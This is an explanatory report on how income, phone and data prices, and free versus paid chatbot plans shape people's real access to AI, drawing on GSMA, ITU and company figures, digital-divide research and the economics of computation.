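# AI Access and Purchasing Power: What Near-Universal Smartphones and Chatbots Conceal

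## What access to AI means and why it can look universal

Access to artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's ability to reach AI systems, use them and benefit from them. For most people this means a chatbot, a program that answers questions, writes text and carries out tasks in response to ordinary language. Two of the most widely used are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Both work on an ordinary smartphone and have a free plan, usually with tighter limits or weaker models than plans with a monthly fee.

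Social scientists have studied unequal access to computers and the internet since the 1990s, mostly under the name "digital divide". Chatbots complicate the problem because anyone with a phone and a connection can open one for free, but companies charge for the most capable models, which are expensive to run. People disagree about how much of the difference in what users get from AI is due to purchasing power, meaning what a person or household can afford to buy after necessities, at local prices.

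### The argument and its opposite

People who think purchasing power decides the matter can grant that phones and chatbots are nearly everywhere. They argue that a phone and an app only let someone start using AI, and that further use depends on money. The same monthly data allowance takes a larger share of a small income. The free plan runs out or uses a weaker model. A subscription at one dollar price is much harder to afford where wages are low, and somebody has to pay for the computation that long or difficult tasks use. Two people with the same app on the same phone can therefore be using very different AI. If better AI also raises earnings, those who could pay this year can pay for more next year. Jan van Dijk's *The “Matthew Effect” and the Rise of Usage Gaps* described such a pattern in earlier digital media, where people who already had many resources benefited first and most. OpenAI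 accepts part of this argument in *The Participation Economy* (2026), a paper for ministers of the G20 group of large economies. The paper lists "affordable usage" among the things people need beyond nominal access, and warns that AI could deepen the advantages of incumbents if only the largest institutions can afford the most capable agents (AI systems that work through a task over many steps).

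AI access can look universal because rich and poor can carry the same phone and open the same free chatbot. Few things this useful have ever been free to both a student in Lagos and a lawyer in London. New technologies also tend to start expensive. Well-off buyers pay the high early price, sales grow, the price falls, and later buyers get a better product for less. If AI follows that course, today's paid model will later be free, and the differences that remain will come from occupation, schooling, language, age and interest. A person whose job gives them no reason to use a chatbot will not use one heavily at any price. Dolničar (2008) described "cyber optimists" who took this view of the internet and expected public policy and the market to close the divide without further effort.

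Even if they agree on current prices, the two sides disagree about how much better the paid product is for the things that matter in a person's life, and about whether cheap AI catches up with expensive AI or stays a fixed distance behind it.

### The headline figures

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, reports 1.2 billion weekly users. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and OpenAI reached a billion active users in less than four years, according to CTV News. On 28 October 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that the Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) compares this with 650 million a year earlier and 950 million in July. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) also gives the billion-user figure, but this is not independent confirmation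 because the figure comes from Alphabet's chief executive.

The two totals should not be added together, because OpenAI counts weekly users, Google counts monthly users, and a person who uses both chatbots appears in both counts. OpenAI also reported that about one in six of the world's internet-connected people use ChatGPT in a given week. That is a very large audience for such a new product, but five in six connected people do not use it in that week, and the fraction excludes people with no internet connection.

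### What a user count leaves out

The first thing user counts leave out is which model people can use. According to Rijo, free Gemini accounts lost access to the Flash and Pro models on 9 October 2026, leaving them with only Flash-Lite. Four days later Google released Gemini 4 Argon, which among consumers is available only to paying subscribers. Free users were counted the same way before and after these changes. Alphabet's results contain no figure for paying subscribers or daily use. OpenAI has disclosed a little more. Earlier in 2026 it reported over 50 million subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, or roughly one in eighteen.

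Weekly user counts also don't measure how often or how heavily people use AI. Someone who asks for one recipe and someone who runs several agents all week each add one to the total. OpenAI's products for longer work, ChatGPT Work and the programming agent Codex, have over 35 million weekly users, equal to about 3% of the company's total, according to OpenAI figures reported in *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026) by the Chinese news site 新浪网. At the same event, OpenAI launched a $500 plan with 25 times the usage of its cheaper Plus subscription, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026).

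People also differ in what they use chatbots for. In OpenAI's analysis of individual accounts, 30.4% of messages concerned work. OpenAI says this probably understates business use, because the data exclude Codex and the accounts that large employers buy. Purposes also vary between countries, even when the product and its price are the same. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) studied 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They sorted the conversations by purpose and calculated the rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, between each purpose's share and national income per head. Schooling tended to take a larger share in poorer countries (−0.64), as did paid work and job-seeking, though less strongly (−0.38). Leisure tended to take a larger share in richer countries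 (0.69).

This fits poorly with the simple account that poor people use AI mainly for amusement and rich people mainly for practical tasks. Studies of the early internet found that more advantaged users spent a larger share of their time on email and news, while less advantaged users spent more of theirs on social media and entertainment. However, Daepp and Slaughter included only people with at least five conversations, and in a poor country in 2024 such people were probably unusually educated.

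Finally, a count does not show whose account it is. An employer may pay for a worker's AI, and a family may share one login. Usage can also differ greatly among paying customers. OpenAI found that in June 2026, the top tenth of its business customers by AI usage generated 8.3 times as many output tokens (pieces of text that a model produces) per active user as the middle tenth, up from 2.6 times in January. Ranking firms by usage guarantees some gap, but it does not explain why the gap more than tripled in five months. OpenAI says that access to models is only part of the explanation, and that the leading firms have also supplied better context, tools and training and redesigned their work. Both sides of the argument can cite this finding, since redesigning work takes both skill and money.

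### Five steps from availability to benefit

Much of the confusion over whether AI is "universal" comes from treating several different conditions as one. It helps to separate five.

1. Availability: a company offers the service where a person lives, whether or not that person can afford or use it.
2. Owning a device: the person has a phone or computer that can run the service, and a working connection.
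3. Using the service: the person opens it at least once in the week or month that the company counts.
4. Depth of use: how capable the model is, how often the person turns to it, how much computation it spends and how demanding the tasks are.
5. Benefit: the person learns more, saves time, earns more or makes a better decision.

Income does not directly affect whether AI is available, which depends on companies and governments. It strongly affects whether people can own a device and pay for data. Price doesn't affect whether they then open a free chatbot, which depends instead on curiosity, language and know-how. Price matters again for deeper use, because computation costs money. Income affects how much people benefit mostly indirectly, because the same good business plan is worth more to someone with the savings to carry it out. The billion-user figures measure how many people open a chatbot,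 the one step that companies have made free.

Scholars drew similar distinctions long before chatbots. In 2003, van Dijk and Kenneth Hacker divided access into four kinds: material (having a computer and a connection), mental (motivation and attitude), skills, and usage (being able to take advantage of opportunities to use the technology). *Learning to Adopt Generative AI* (2024) includes their scheme in its survey of definitions. In *From the 'Digital Divide' to 'Digital Inequality'* (2001), DiMaggio and Hargittai argued for shifting attention from who has the internet to inequality among the people who have it. They named five things that vary among those people: equipment, freedom to use the internet where and when they like, help available from others, what they use it for, and skill. Money can buy equipment and a private place to use it, but it buys skill only slowly, through schooling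 and practice.

### The levels of the digital divide

This work led researchers to distinguish three levels of digital divide. The first-level divide is inequality in having a technology, the second-level divide is inequality in how people use it and with what skill, and the third-level divide is inequality in the benefit they gain. Of the five steps above, availability and owning a device belong to the first level, depth of use to the second, and benefit to the third. Using the service at all falls between the first and second levels. *Digital inequalities in the sharing economy* gives van Dijk's dates for this research, with work on the first level running from 1995 to 2003, the second starting in 2004, and the third in 2012.

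The phrase "second-level" goes back to Hargittai's *Second-Level Digital Divide* (2001), written at a time much like the present. The number of Americans online had risen from 25 million in 1995 to 83 million in 1999, and most studies still sorted people into users and non-users. Hargittai drew internet users at random from households in one New Jersey county and recorded how each of them looked for information at a computer. Preliminary results from about sixty people showed large differences in the time they needed to find the same kinds of information. The sample was small and local, but the reasoning does not depend on it. As more people go online, counting users becomes a less useful way to measure inequality.

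### Do gaps close as use spreads?

Researchers also disagree about whether gaps in access close over time. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (Watanabe, 2026) traces this debate to work by Pippa Norris in 2001 and by van Dijk and Hacker in 2003. On the normalization view, privileged groups adopt a technology early, their demand slows once most of them have it, prices fall, and the rest catch up. On the stratification view, the groups that started ahead stay ahead because their money, schooling and contacts keep giving them an edge. Van Dijk and Hacker combined the two views, expecting gaps in physical access to narrow once nearly everyone was connected and gaps in skills and usage to grow.

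The history of past technologies does not settle the disagreement, since those technologies spread at different speeds and for different reasons. DiMaggio and Cohen's *Information Inequality and Network Externalities* compares American households' adoption of television from 1948 to 1957 with their adoption of the internet from 1994 to 2002. It uses network externalities to explain why some technologies spread more evenly than others. A network externality exists when a product becomes more valuable to each owner as more people own it. Email has this property, but a television works well even if nobody else on the street has one.

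Testing either view for AI requires a measure, and the choice of measure can decide the answer. Where income is a continuous quantity, economists use income elasticity, the percentage change in use that goes with a 1% difference in income:

income elasticity = percentage difference in use ÷ percentage difference in income

An income elasticity of 0.5 means that a household with 10% more income uses about 5% more AI. If the elasticity is above 1, use rises faster than income, as it does for luxuries. If it is between 0 and 1, use rises more slowly than income, as it does for most necessities. Richer households also tend to have more schooling and more desk jobs, so an elasticity does not by itself show that higher income causes the greater use.

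Two simpler measures can be used to compare two groups. The point gap is the difference between their rates of use in percentage points, and the ratio gap is one rate divided by the other. In a hypothetical country where 10% of richer people and 2% of poorer people use a chatbot, the point gap is 8 and the ratio gap is 5. If the rates rise to 60% and 30% some years later, the point gap widens to 30 while the ratio gap narrows to 2. An optimist could truthfully report that use grew fifteenfold among the poor and sixfold among the rich, while a pessimist could truthfully report that the gap grew by 22 points.

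Watanabe applied both measures to education, using European surveys of people aged 16 to 74. For each country, Watanabe looked for a year when the share who had used the internet was similar to the share who had used generative AI (AI that produces text, images and the like) in 2025. Sixteen of 35 countries had such a year. Among them, the median gap between people with high and low education was 28.6 percentage points for AI, against 56.4 for the internet at the same stage. The median ratio was about 2.8 for AI and 3.9 for the internet. The two measures disagree in Malta, where the AI gap is smaller than the internet gap was in points (about 57 against 63) but larger as a ratio (4.8 against 3.2).

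On its face this favours normalization, because AI has reached the less educated sooner than the internet did. The point result is the more robust of the two, though it shrinks to 10 or 11 points in checks that allow for changes in the population's education. The ratio result loses statistical significance when Watanabe drops the countries whose matching year was the first on record. The matched countries also exclude most of those where the internet spread early, and the low-education group probably contains many teenagers still at school, who adopt chatbots readily. Education is also only a rough proxy for income. The survey recorded whether a person had used generative AI at all in the last three months, the kind of yes-or-no measure that Hargittai had found inadequate in 2001.

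## Phones and data: who can get online at all

Using a free chatbot still requires an internet connection and a device that can run it. In poorer countries the device is usually a phone. Mobile networks accounted for 84% of broadband connections in low- and middle-income countries in 2024, according to *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025) from the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. The GSMA tracks handset and data prices in more than a hundred countries and interviews phone owners and non-owners face to face. Its members gain when more people go online, so it has a reason to argue for cheaper phones.

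### Users, the usage gap and the coverage gap

The GSMA divides the world's population into three groups. Users have mobile internet on a device of their own. People in the usage gap live within reach of a signal but do not use mobile internet on their own device, and people in the coverage gap have no signal. The GSMA (2026) updated these counts in September 2026, and its research arm, GSMA Intelligence, puts the new share of users at 59%.

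| Group | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Users, on their own device | 4.7 billion (58%) | 4.8 billion (59%) |
| Usage gap | 3.1 billion (38%) | 3.1 billion (about 38%) |
| Coverage gap | about 0.3 billion (4%) | about 0.3 billion (about 4%) |

About 300 million people can't use mobile internet because they have no signal, and other obstacles keep roughly ten times as many offline. In Africa, networks reach 92% of the population, but only 28% use mobile internet on their own devices, according to GSMA's *Africa’s Digital Progress Accelerates, but 64% Usage Gap Shows Next Challenge* (2026). The 64% in between already have coverage, so building more towers would do little for them.

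Growth is also slowing. About 160 million people started using mobile internet in 2025, down from 190 million the year before. At that pace, it would take more than nineteen years to bring everyone in today's usage gap online, even if the population stopped growing.

### Why phone counts mislead

Reports on the spread of smartphones often count connections, meaning active SIM cards, and many people have more than one. The world had 9.2 billion mobile subscriptions in 2025, more than its population, according to Creamer Media's *Global number of internet users increases but the digital divide remains* (2026). Second SIM cards are common in poorer countries too, where customers may switch between networks for a better signal or a cheaper offer. In the typical country that the GSMA surveyed in 2024, about half of actual and likely buyers said it was "very important" that their next phone hold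 several SIM cards.

Smartphone figures can differ widely depending on whether they count connections or people. TechAfrica News (2026) gives smartphone "adoption" in sub-Saharan Africa as 54% in 2024. For the same year, TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens* reports that only 24% of Africans owned a smartphone, against 56% of people worldwide. The second figure includes North Africa, which is richer, so the difference in region should make it higher. The 54% is most likely a share of connections. If 24 people in a village of 100 each own a smartphone with two SIM cards, and another 40 each own a basic phone with one, smartphones account for 48 of the village's 88 connections, or 55%, although only 24% of the villagers own one.

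Not everyone who owns a phone goes online. In Africa in 2025, 66% of people owned a mobile phone, but 36% used the internet. Many of these phones can only make calls and send texts.

Some people go online without owning a phone, which largely explains why estimates of how many people are offline differ. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet, which leaves 2 billion offline (ITU, 2026). The GSMA counts 3.4 billion people who do not use mobile internet. This figure includes people who borrow a sister's phone or go online only at a school computer, whom the ITU counts as internet users.

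About 710 million people went online through shared or secondary devices in 2024, according to TelecomLead's *Mobile Internet Adoption Surges in 2024, But 3.1 bn People Remain Offline*. The GSMA's three groups add up to 100% without a separate category for them, so most of these people must be counted in the usage gap. The usage gap therefore overstates how many people within coverage have no way to open a chatbot.

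Still, a borrowed phone gives poorer access than an owned one. The GSMA found that in countries where sharing is common, borrowers use phones less often and for fewer activities than owners do. Sharing probably makes a chatbot less useful to a greater degree than it does a weather page. A chatbot is useful partly because it is at hand when a question arises, and people may not want to ask about a debt or a pregnancy on a relative's phone, where the conversation stays in the history.

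### How much of the usage gap is about price

About 2.1 billion (68%) of the 3.1 billion people in the usage gap at the end of 2024 owned no mobile phone of any kind. The other billion owned a phone but did not use mobile internet on it. The GSMA's 2026 release is less exact, reporting that most of the group lacks an internet-enabled device.

When the GSMA asked people in low- and middle-income countries what kept them from mobile internet, the most common answer overall was affordability, chiefly of the phone. Lack of digital skills came second in the 2026 results. "Too expensive" can mean that a person doesn't have the money, or that they have it but think the internet isn't worth the price. A farmer who can't read and knows of nothing online in the local language might give the same answer as a student who badly wants a phone and can't pay for one. The GSMA recognises this distinction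 when it recommends raising people's willingness to pay as well as their ability.

The GSMA also found that most people who own an internet-enabled phone, particularly a smartphone, use mobile internet, which is consistent with lack of a phone being the main obstacle. However, people who buy smartphones already want the internet, so giving phones to everyone else would probably lead to less use than the rate among current owners suggests.

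Many more people could afford a phone if prices were lower. The GSMA considers a phone likely to be affordable when it costs 15–20% of monthly gross domestic product (GDP) per head. On its 2024 figures, a $50 phone would be affordable to about 750 million people in the usage gap, a $30 phone to 1.6 billion and a $20 phone to about 2.2 billion. Around 5% of the world's population live within coverage but could not afford even a $10 phone.

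Phones were already on sale for $50 or less in many countries, so some of the 750 million people must have stayed offline for reasons other than the handset's price. They may have lacked the skills, the interest or the money for data. The handset's price could still account for most of the usage gap, but the estimates show only how many people could afford a phone, and some of them would choose not to buy one.

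### What a phone and a month of data cost

The GSMA's measure of affordability is a simple ratio:

cost burden = price ÷ monthly GDP per head

The GSMA uses the price of the cheapest new internet-enabled handset that operators or shops sell in a country, and of the cheapest data plan that provides at least 1, 5 or 20 gigabytes (GB) a month. It then takes the median across countries, so a small country counts as much as India. For the poorest fifth of the population, it replaces average income with that group's average, using data from the World Bank and other bodies.

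Two features of this method make phones look more affordable than they are. GDP includes company profits and government spending, so GDP per head is higher than what most people have to spend. The cheapest handset may also be a feature phone, which has a keypad and a basic browser and may not run a chatbot's app. On the other hand, the GSMA leaves out second-hand phones, which can cost much less than new ones.

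The median entry-level phone in low- and middle-income countries cost about $54 in 2024, up from $50 a year earlier. In sub-Saharan Africa it cost about $39, but that was a larger share of local income. The table shows each cost as a percentage of monthly income, using GDP per head as the measure of average income.

| Purchase and buyer | Low- and middle-income countries | Sub-Saharan Africa |
|---|---|---|
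| Entry-level phone, average income, 2024 | 16% | 26% |
| Entry-level phone, poorest fifth, 2024 | 48% | 87% |
| Entry-level phone, poorest fifth, 2025 | 44% | 76% |
| 1 GB of data a month, average income, 2024 | 1.3% | below 2% |
| 20 GB of data a month, average income, 2024 | about 3.5% | 14% |

The apparent improvement for the poorest fifth between 2024 and 2025 may not be real. The GSMA's previous report put the cost of a phone in 2023 at 17.9% of average income. The next report lowered that 2023 figure to 16%, mainly because the International Monetary Fund had revised its GDP figures, not because phones had become cheaper. A similar revision could account for part of the fall from 48% to 44%.

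Data prices have improved more clearly. The median cost of 5 GB a month fell from 3.0% of average income in 2020 to 1.8% in 2024. The ITU's target is for entry-level broadband to cost less than 2% of average income, and two thirds of the low- and middle-income countries with price data now meet it for 1 GB. Sub-Saharan Africa's median fell below 2% for the first time in 2024. The ITU has set the same target for the poorest 40% of each population, which 63% of countries miss.

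Phones are least affordable in South Asia relative to average income, but data there is cheap. In the typical South Asian country, even the poorest 40% can buy 5 GB for less than 2% of their income. In sub-Saharan Africa, both phones and data are expensive. It is the only region where most countries miss the 2% target for 5 GB, and the poorest 40% would have to spend a third of their income on 20 GB.

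Chatting by text uses little data. A thousand words of plain text take up about six kilobytes. Even if each question and answer used 100 kilobytes, to allow for everything else the app sends, 1 GB would be enough for ten thousand of them. The price of data is therefore a minor obstacle to using a chatbot by text, once a person has any data at all. Video, by contrast, can use up 1 GB in an hour or two, and sending photographs or long recordings to a chatbot also uses more data than text. According to Creamer Media's summary of ITU data, a typical user in a high-income country generates nearly eight times as much mobile data as one in a low-income country.

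### One household's costs

If a $39 phone costs 87% of one person's monthly income in the poorest fifth of sub-Saharan Africa, that income is about $45, and a family of five has about $225 a month. These incomes are approximate because the phone price and the percentage are both regional medians and may come from different countries. If food, rent, fuel and other necessities take 80% of the family's income, it has about $45 a month left for everything else.

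One phone costs $39, nearly all of a month's spare money. At the regional median price, 1 GB of data a month costs at most about $3, or 7% of the spare money. A 20 GB plan would cost about $21, almost half of it. Phones for both parents and the eldest child would cost $117, more than two and a half months' spare money, and three 1 GB plans would add $9 a month.

The phone is the larger obstacle even though it costs less than data. A $39 phone that lasts three years works out to about a dollar a month, while 1 GB of data a month costs $3. But a family can buy data in small amounts and skip it in a bad month, whereas it has to pay for the phone all at once. A family that can save $5 a month needs eight months to buy one, and a single illness can use up the savings. The GSMA similarly argues that many people who cannot pay for a phone upfront could repay the cost over time, which is why programmes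 for cheaper phones often involve credit.

The 87% figure compares the phone's price with one person's income. For the whole family in the example, a single phone takes about 17% of a month's income, which is painful but possible. Many poor families can therefore afford one phone but not one for each member, which fits with the large number of people who borrow phones.

### Women and rural areas

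In low- and middle-income countries, women are 14% less likely than men to own a smartphone. GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026) puts the equivalent figure for men at 595 million. Income accounts for part of the difference. An entry-level phone costs the average woman 23% of her monthly income and the average man 12% of his, because fewer women have paid work and those who do are paid less.

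Affordability alone cannot explain why fewer women than men own phones. Many women share a household budget with a man, and whether they get a phone depends partly on who decides how to spend the money. The GSMA also cites social norms and differences in education that restrict women's phone ownership, and cheaper phones would not remove either.

Across the countries the GSMA surveyed, people in rural areas were on average 29% less likely to own a smartphone than people in towns. The same phone costs more in a village than in a large city because of transport, middlemen's commissions and the small number of sellers, and the cheapest model on the national market may not be sold in the village. The GSMA's national figures therefore understate the cost for rural buyers, who also tend to have lower incomes.

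### Memory chips and the price of phones in 2026

Most of these prices predate a sharp rise in the cost of memory chips. The GSMA, citing the market research firm Counterpoint, reports that memory prices more than doubled between the third quarter of 2025 and early 2026, then rose another 80–90% in the second quarter of 2026. Together, these increases made memory at least 3.6 times as expensive in less than a year.

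The GSMA attributes the increase to demand from data centres and other AI infrastructure. Phones and AI servers both need memory, and chipmakers can earn more by selling to the companies that pay most. People who have never used a chatbot are in effect competing for chips with the firms that run them. Memory also tends to make up a larger share of the cost of a cheap phone than of an expensive one, and a manufacturer with a thin profit on each handset can do little except raise the price or stop making it.

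Entry-level phones have become more expensive. The GSMA reports that their prices have risen sharply, without giving a figure. It expects 2026 to bring the largest annual fall in smartphone shipments on record, mainly because sales of phones under $100 have collapsed. Pham (2026), in *Global smartphone shipments fall 20% as memory costs push up prices*, reports Counterpoint's estimate that third-quarter shipments were 20% lower than a year earlier. Both accounts rely on Counterpoint, so they are not fully independent, and the GSMA is also lobbying chipmakers to supply more affordable parts. But such a large fall in shipments would be hard to explain if phone prices had barely risen.

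Phones under $100 are important in the poorest regions, and they made up more than a third of shipments to the Middle East and Africa in 2024. For the family in the example, a $10 increase would raise the price of the phone from 87% of one person's monthly income to 109%. The GSMA now considers the $20 and $30 phones in its projections out of reach. Electronics usually get cheaper over time, which lets poorer buyers catch up. If memory stays expensive, that pattern will have reversed for phones, the product most of these buyers need first.

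### What a cheap phone cannot do

A person with a cheap phone can use most of what a free chatbot offers, because the model runs on the company's servers and the phone only sends and displays messages. The phone still restricts some uses, and in sub-Saharan Africa as many as 60% of mobile internet users have a feature phone or a smartphone limited to older 3G networks. *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿* (王, 2026) gives the ITU's estimate that 5G reaches 86% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones. A slow connection is enough for text but makes live voice and video frustrating.

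Some AI models run on the phone itself. This has obvious attractions for a poor user, since such a model needs no signal, uses no data and has no daily message limit. The difficulty is memory. A model consists of a large set of numbers called parameters, and the phone has to hold them in working memory while the model runs:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A small model with 3 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, needs 1.5 GB of memory, and one with 8 billion needs 4 GB. The conversation text, operating system and other apps take up memory too. A cheap smartphone may have only 2 to 4 GB in total, so the smaller model would barely fit and the larger one would not. A feature phone cannot run either. The people who would benefit most from offline AI are therefore the least likely to own a phone that can run it, and higher memory prices make this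 worse. Better compression could help, but even a well-compressed small model is much weaker than those companies run on their servers.

Screen size also limits what people can do with AI. A phone is fine for asking a question or drafting a message, but it is poor for comparing two versions of a contract, checking the formulas in a spreadsheet or reading a few hundred lines of code, all tasks where a capable model can save hours. Someone without a computer can ask a chatbot to write a program but may have nowhere convenient to run it. In countries where a phone is often the only way to get online, many people can therefore use AI for short tasks but get little help from it with long ones, whatever plan they are on.

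Agents may weaken this limit. If an agent can write, run and test a program on a remote computer, its user only has to describe the task and judge the result, and a phone may be enough for that. But a small screen still makes it hard to judge the result of a long task, and an agent that works for an hour uses far more computation than a chatbot answering a question.

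## What more money buys: free, paid and metered AI

Once a person is online, the AI they can use depends largely on how much computation somebody pays for. On a free plan the company pays, sometimes with help from advertisers, and on a paid plan the subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee. With metered use, the customer pays for each piece of text the model reads or writes, so longer tasks cost more.

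### What the plans include

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI offered individuals a free version of ChatGPT and five paid ones. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* gives US prices of $8 a month for Go and $20 for Plus, and its *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists versions of Pro at $100, $200 and $500. The plans differ most in the model they include. Luna is OpenAI's fastest and cheapest model, Sol is stronger, and Astra is the strongest. The table combines plan details from OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* with advertising rules from its *Ads in ChatGPT*.

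| ChatGPT plan | Main chat model | Reasoning effort | Access to Astra | Ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, $0 | Luna | "Think" button, also using Luna | No | Possible |
| Go, $8 | Luna | "Think" button, also using Luna | No | Possible |
| Plus, $20 | Sol | Up to High | Only in the agents Work and Codex | None |
| Pro, $100 or $200 | Sol | Up to Extra High | In chat too, with usage limits | None |

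The $500 plan adds a faster way of running the best models.

OpenAI announced in early October that free and Go users would move to GPT-6 Luna, according to News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026). OpenAI's help pages still listed the older GPT-5.6 Luna after the announcement. Either way, people on these plans get the cheapest model in the range.

In June 2026, free users could send ChatGPT ten messages every five hours before it switched them to a weaker model, according to Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026). OpenAI dropped the limit on text chats in August, apart from safeguards against abuse, but its *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* still lists separate limits on file uploads, image creation, voice and data analysis.

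This made Go a worse deal, because one of its main attractions had been allowing ten times as many messages as the free plan. Go subscribers now pay $8 for the same text model as free users, and they may still see ads. They do get extras, such as up to three hours of voice conversation a day, though on a smaller voice model than Plus subscribers use.

Free users can turn the ads off without paying, but OpenAI then allows them fewer messages and removes some tools, including image creation. In effect, users who keep the ads exchange their attention for more computation. OpenAI says that advertisers do not influence answers and that it does not show ads beside conversations about health or politics.

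Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, has a similar range of models: Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable, from least to most capable. The contents in the next table come from Anthropic, and the prices from AI Toolbox's *Claude Pricing* (2026).

| Claude plan | Models | Weekly usage | Coding agent and Research tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, $0 | Haiku, Sonnet | "Limited" | No |
| Pro, $20 | Adds Opus; Fable costs extra | 1× | Yes |
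| Max, $100 | Adds Fable, for up to half of weekly usage | 5× | Yes |
| Ultra, $200 | As Max | 10× | Yes |

The weekly allowance rises exactly in proportion to the price, so customers who spend more get no bulk discount on usage. The more expensive plans do add Fable and monthly credits for metered use equal to the subscription fee. The free plan still has web search, voice, memory and file creation.

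A plan can also get worse while its price stays the same, as happened to free Gemini users in October. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*, Anthropic stopped including Fable in its $20 plan in July 2026, gave subscribers a one-time $100 credit, and then charged them metered prices for it.

Employers make these choices for their workers. A Claude team seat costs $25 or $125 a month, and only the $125 seat includes Fable. On ChatGPT's business plan, a standard seat includes 15 messages a month to the top model and a premium seat includes 50 a week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. Two colleagues on the same salary can therefore have very different AI at work, depending on which seats their manager bought.

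### Paying by the amount used

Metered prices show more directly what a task costs. Companies charge by the token, which in English is about three quarters of a word. Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes, including its reasoning. Rereading text it has recently processed costs $0.20 per million tokens.

Asking Fable 5.2 a question with 1,000 tokens of background and getting a 500-token answer costs 2.8 cents, of which 0.8 cents is for reading and 2 cents is for writing. If the model also writes 20,000 reasoning tokens, the cost rises to about 83 cents. An agent that reads 500,000 new tokens, rereads 5 million and writes 300,000 costs $17, with $4 for reading, $1 for rereading and $12 for writing. So $20 pays for about 700 short answers, 24 answers with long reasoning or one agent job of this size.

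The bill can rise thirtyfold while the price per token stays the same, because the amount of text grows. OpenAI says that using a higher reasoning effort with its own models can likewise raise the total cost without changing the price per token.

Metered use suits people with little money because they can buy a little at a time, as with a small data bundle. Someone with a hundred short questions a month would pay Anthropic $2.80 for its best public model, much less than any subscription that includes it. But metered access is mainly for software developers, and a beginner may not know that it exists or how to set it up. Starting a task without knowing what it will cost also takes some confidence.

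Customers can also pay for speed. Anthropic charges double for a mode that runs Fable up to 2.5 times faster. The $500 plan is the only Pro plan that includes OpenAI's fastest mode, which uses up a subscriber's allowance at eight times the standard rate. Faster answers aren't necessarily better, but a professional who gets them sooner can try more ideas in a working day.

### Models that are not on general sale

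No consumer plan includes Anthropic's Mythos models. The company restricts them to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, a restriction that Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported for Mythos 5.1. Safeguards on Fable, the public model, send many biology and cybersecurity questions to weaker models because Fable's abilities in these fields could help someone build a weapon or attack a network. Researchers can apply for verification to have those safeguards adjusted.

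Outside these subjects, the public may be missing little. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. The restriction matters far more to security researchers and virologists, whose access depends more on passing Anthropic's checks than on income. A modestly paid scientist at a recognised laboratory may get access that a wealthy amateur can't buy.

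### How more computation can improve an answer

A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token takes computation. A company can spend more on a question by using a larger model, which does more computation per token, or by letting the model write more reasoning tokens before answering, so it can work in steps, check a result and go back when something is wrong. Subscribers control part of this spending. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of reasoning effort for developers, and how high ChatGPT subscribers can set the effort depends on their plan.

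Another method is to make several attempts and keep the best. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, then the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, ten attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one success. But the user also needs a way to recognise the good attempt. A programmer can run tests to see which version of a program works. Someone choosing between ten drafts of a business plan has no such test, so they gain much less from the extra drafts.

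Over a limited range, test scores often rise with the logarithm of spending:

score = *a* + *b* log₁₀(spend)

Here *spend* is the computing cost per task in dollars, *a* is the score at $1, and *b* is the number of points gained each time spending rises tenfold. On a hypothetical test where *a* is 50 and *b* is 10, a model scores 40% at 10 cents per task, 50% at $1, 60% at $10 and 70% at $100. Going from 50% to 60% costs an extra $9 per task, and going from 60% to 70% costs another $90. Doubling spending at any level adds about 3 points.

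If this formula holds, the gap between two users' scores depends on the ratio of their spending. Someone who can spend $10 on a task scores ten points higher than someone who can spend $1, and ten points lower than someone who can spend $100. The formula uses the cost of a single task, so a $200 subscription does not mean ten times as much computation on every question as a $20 one. The formula must also stop holding at some level of spending, because no score can exceed 100%.

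Muennighoff and colleagues published a curve of this kind in *s1* (2025), plotting accuracy against the number of reasoning tokens used. Each time their model was about to stop reasoning, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. Its score on a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition rose from 15 correct (50%) to 17 (57%). The curve flattened after about six extensions, and further ones could make the model repeat itself in loops. Thirty problems are too few to determine the curve's exact shape, but early gains followed by flattening are what one would expect if a model can produce only a limited number of useful ideas about a problem.

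### Where extra spending adds little

Spending more can bring almost no gain. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives costs and scores for two models on the same coding test. One scored 70% at $8.23 a task, and the other 70.5% at $17.32. Under the hypothetical formula above, doubling the cost would have added about 3 points, but here the customer would get half a point. Somebody who picks the more expensive model because of its price may therefore be wasting money. Since these are two different models, the comparison can't show how either would score with a larger budget.

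More reasoning can make results worse. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business, the model did best at high effort, which is below the maximum setting, according to a correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to abandon a sensible plan. Extra computation also helps little when the model already answers correctly, or when it lacks a fact that only the user knows, such as what a landlord agreed to.

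Newer models can also remove the reason to pay more. OpenAI describes GPT-6.1 Sol as close to Astra's level in coding and professional work, at one fifth of the price per token.

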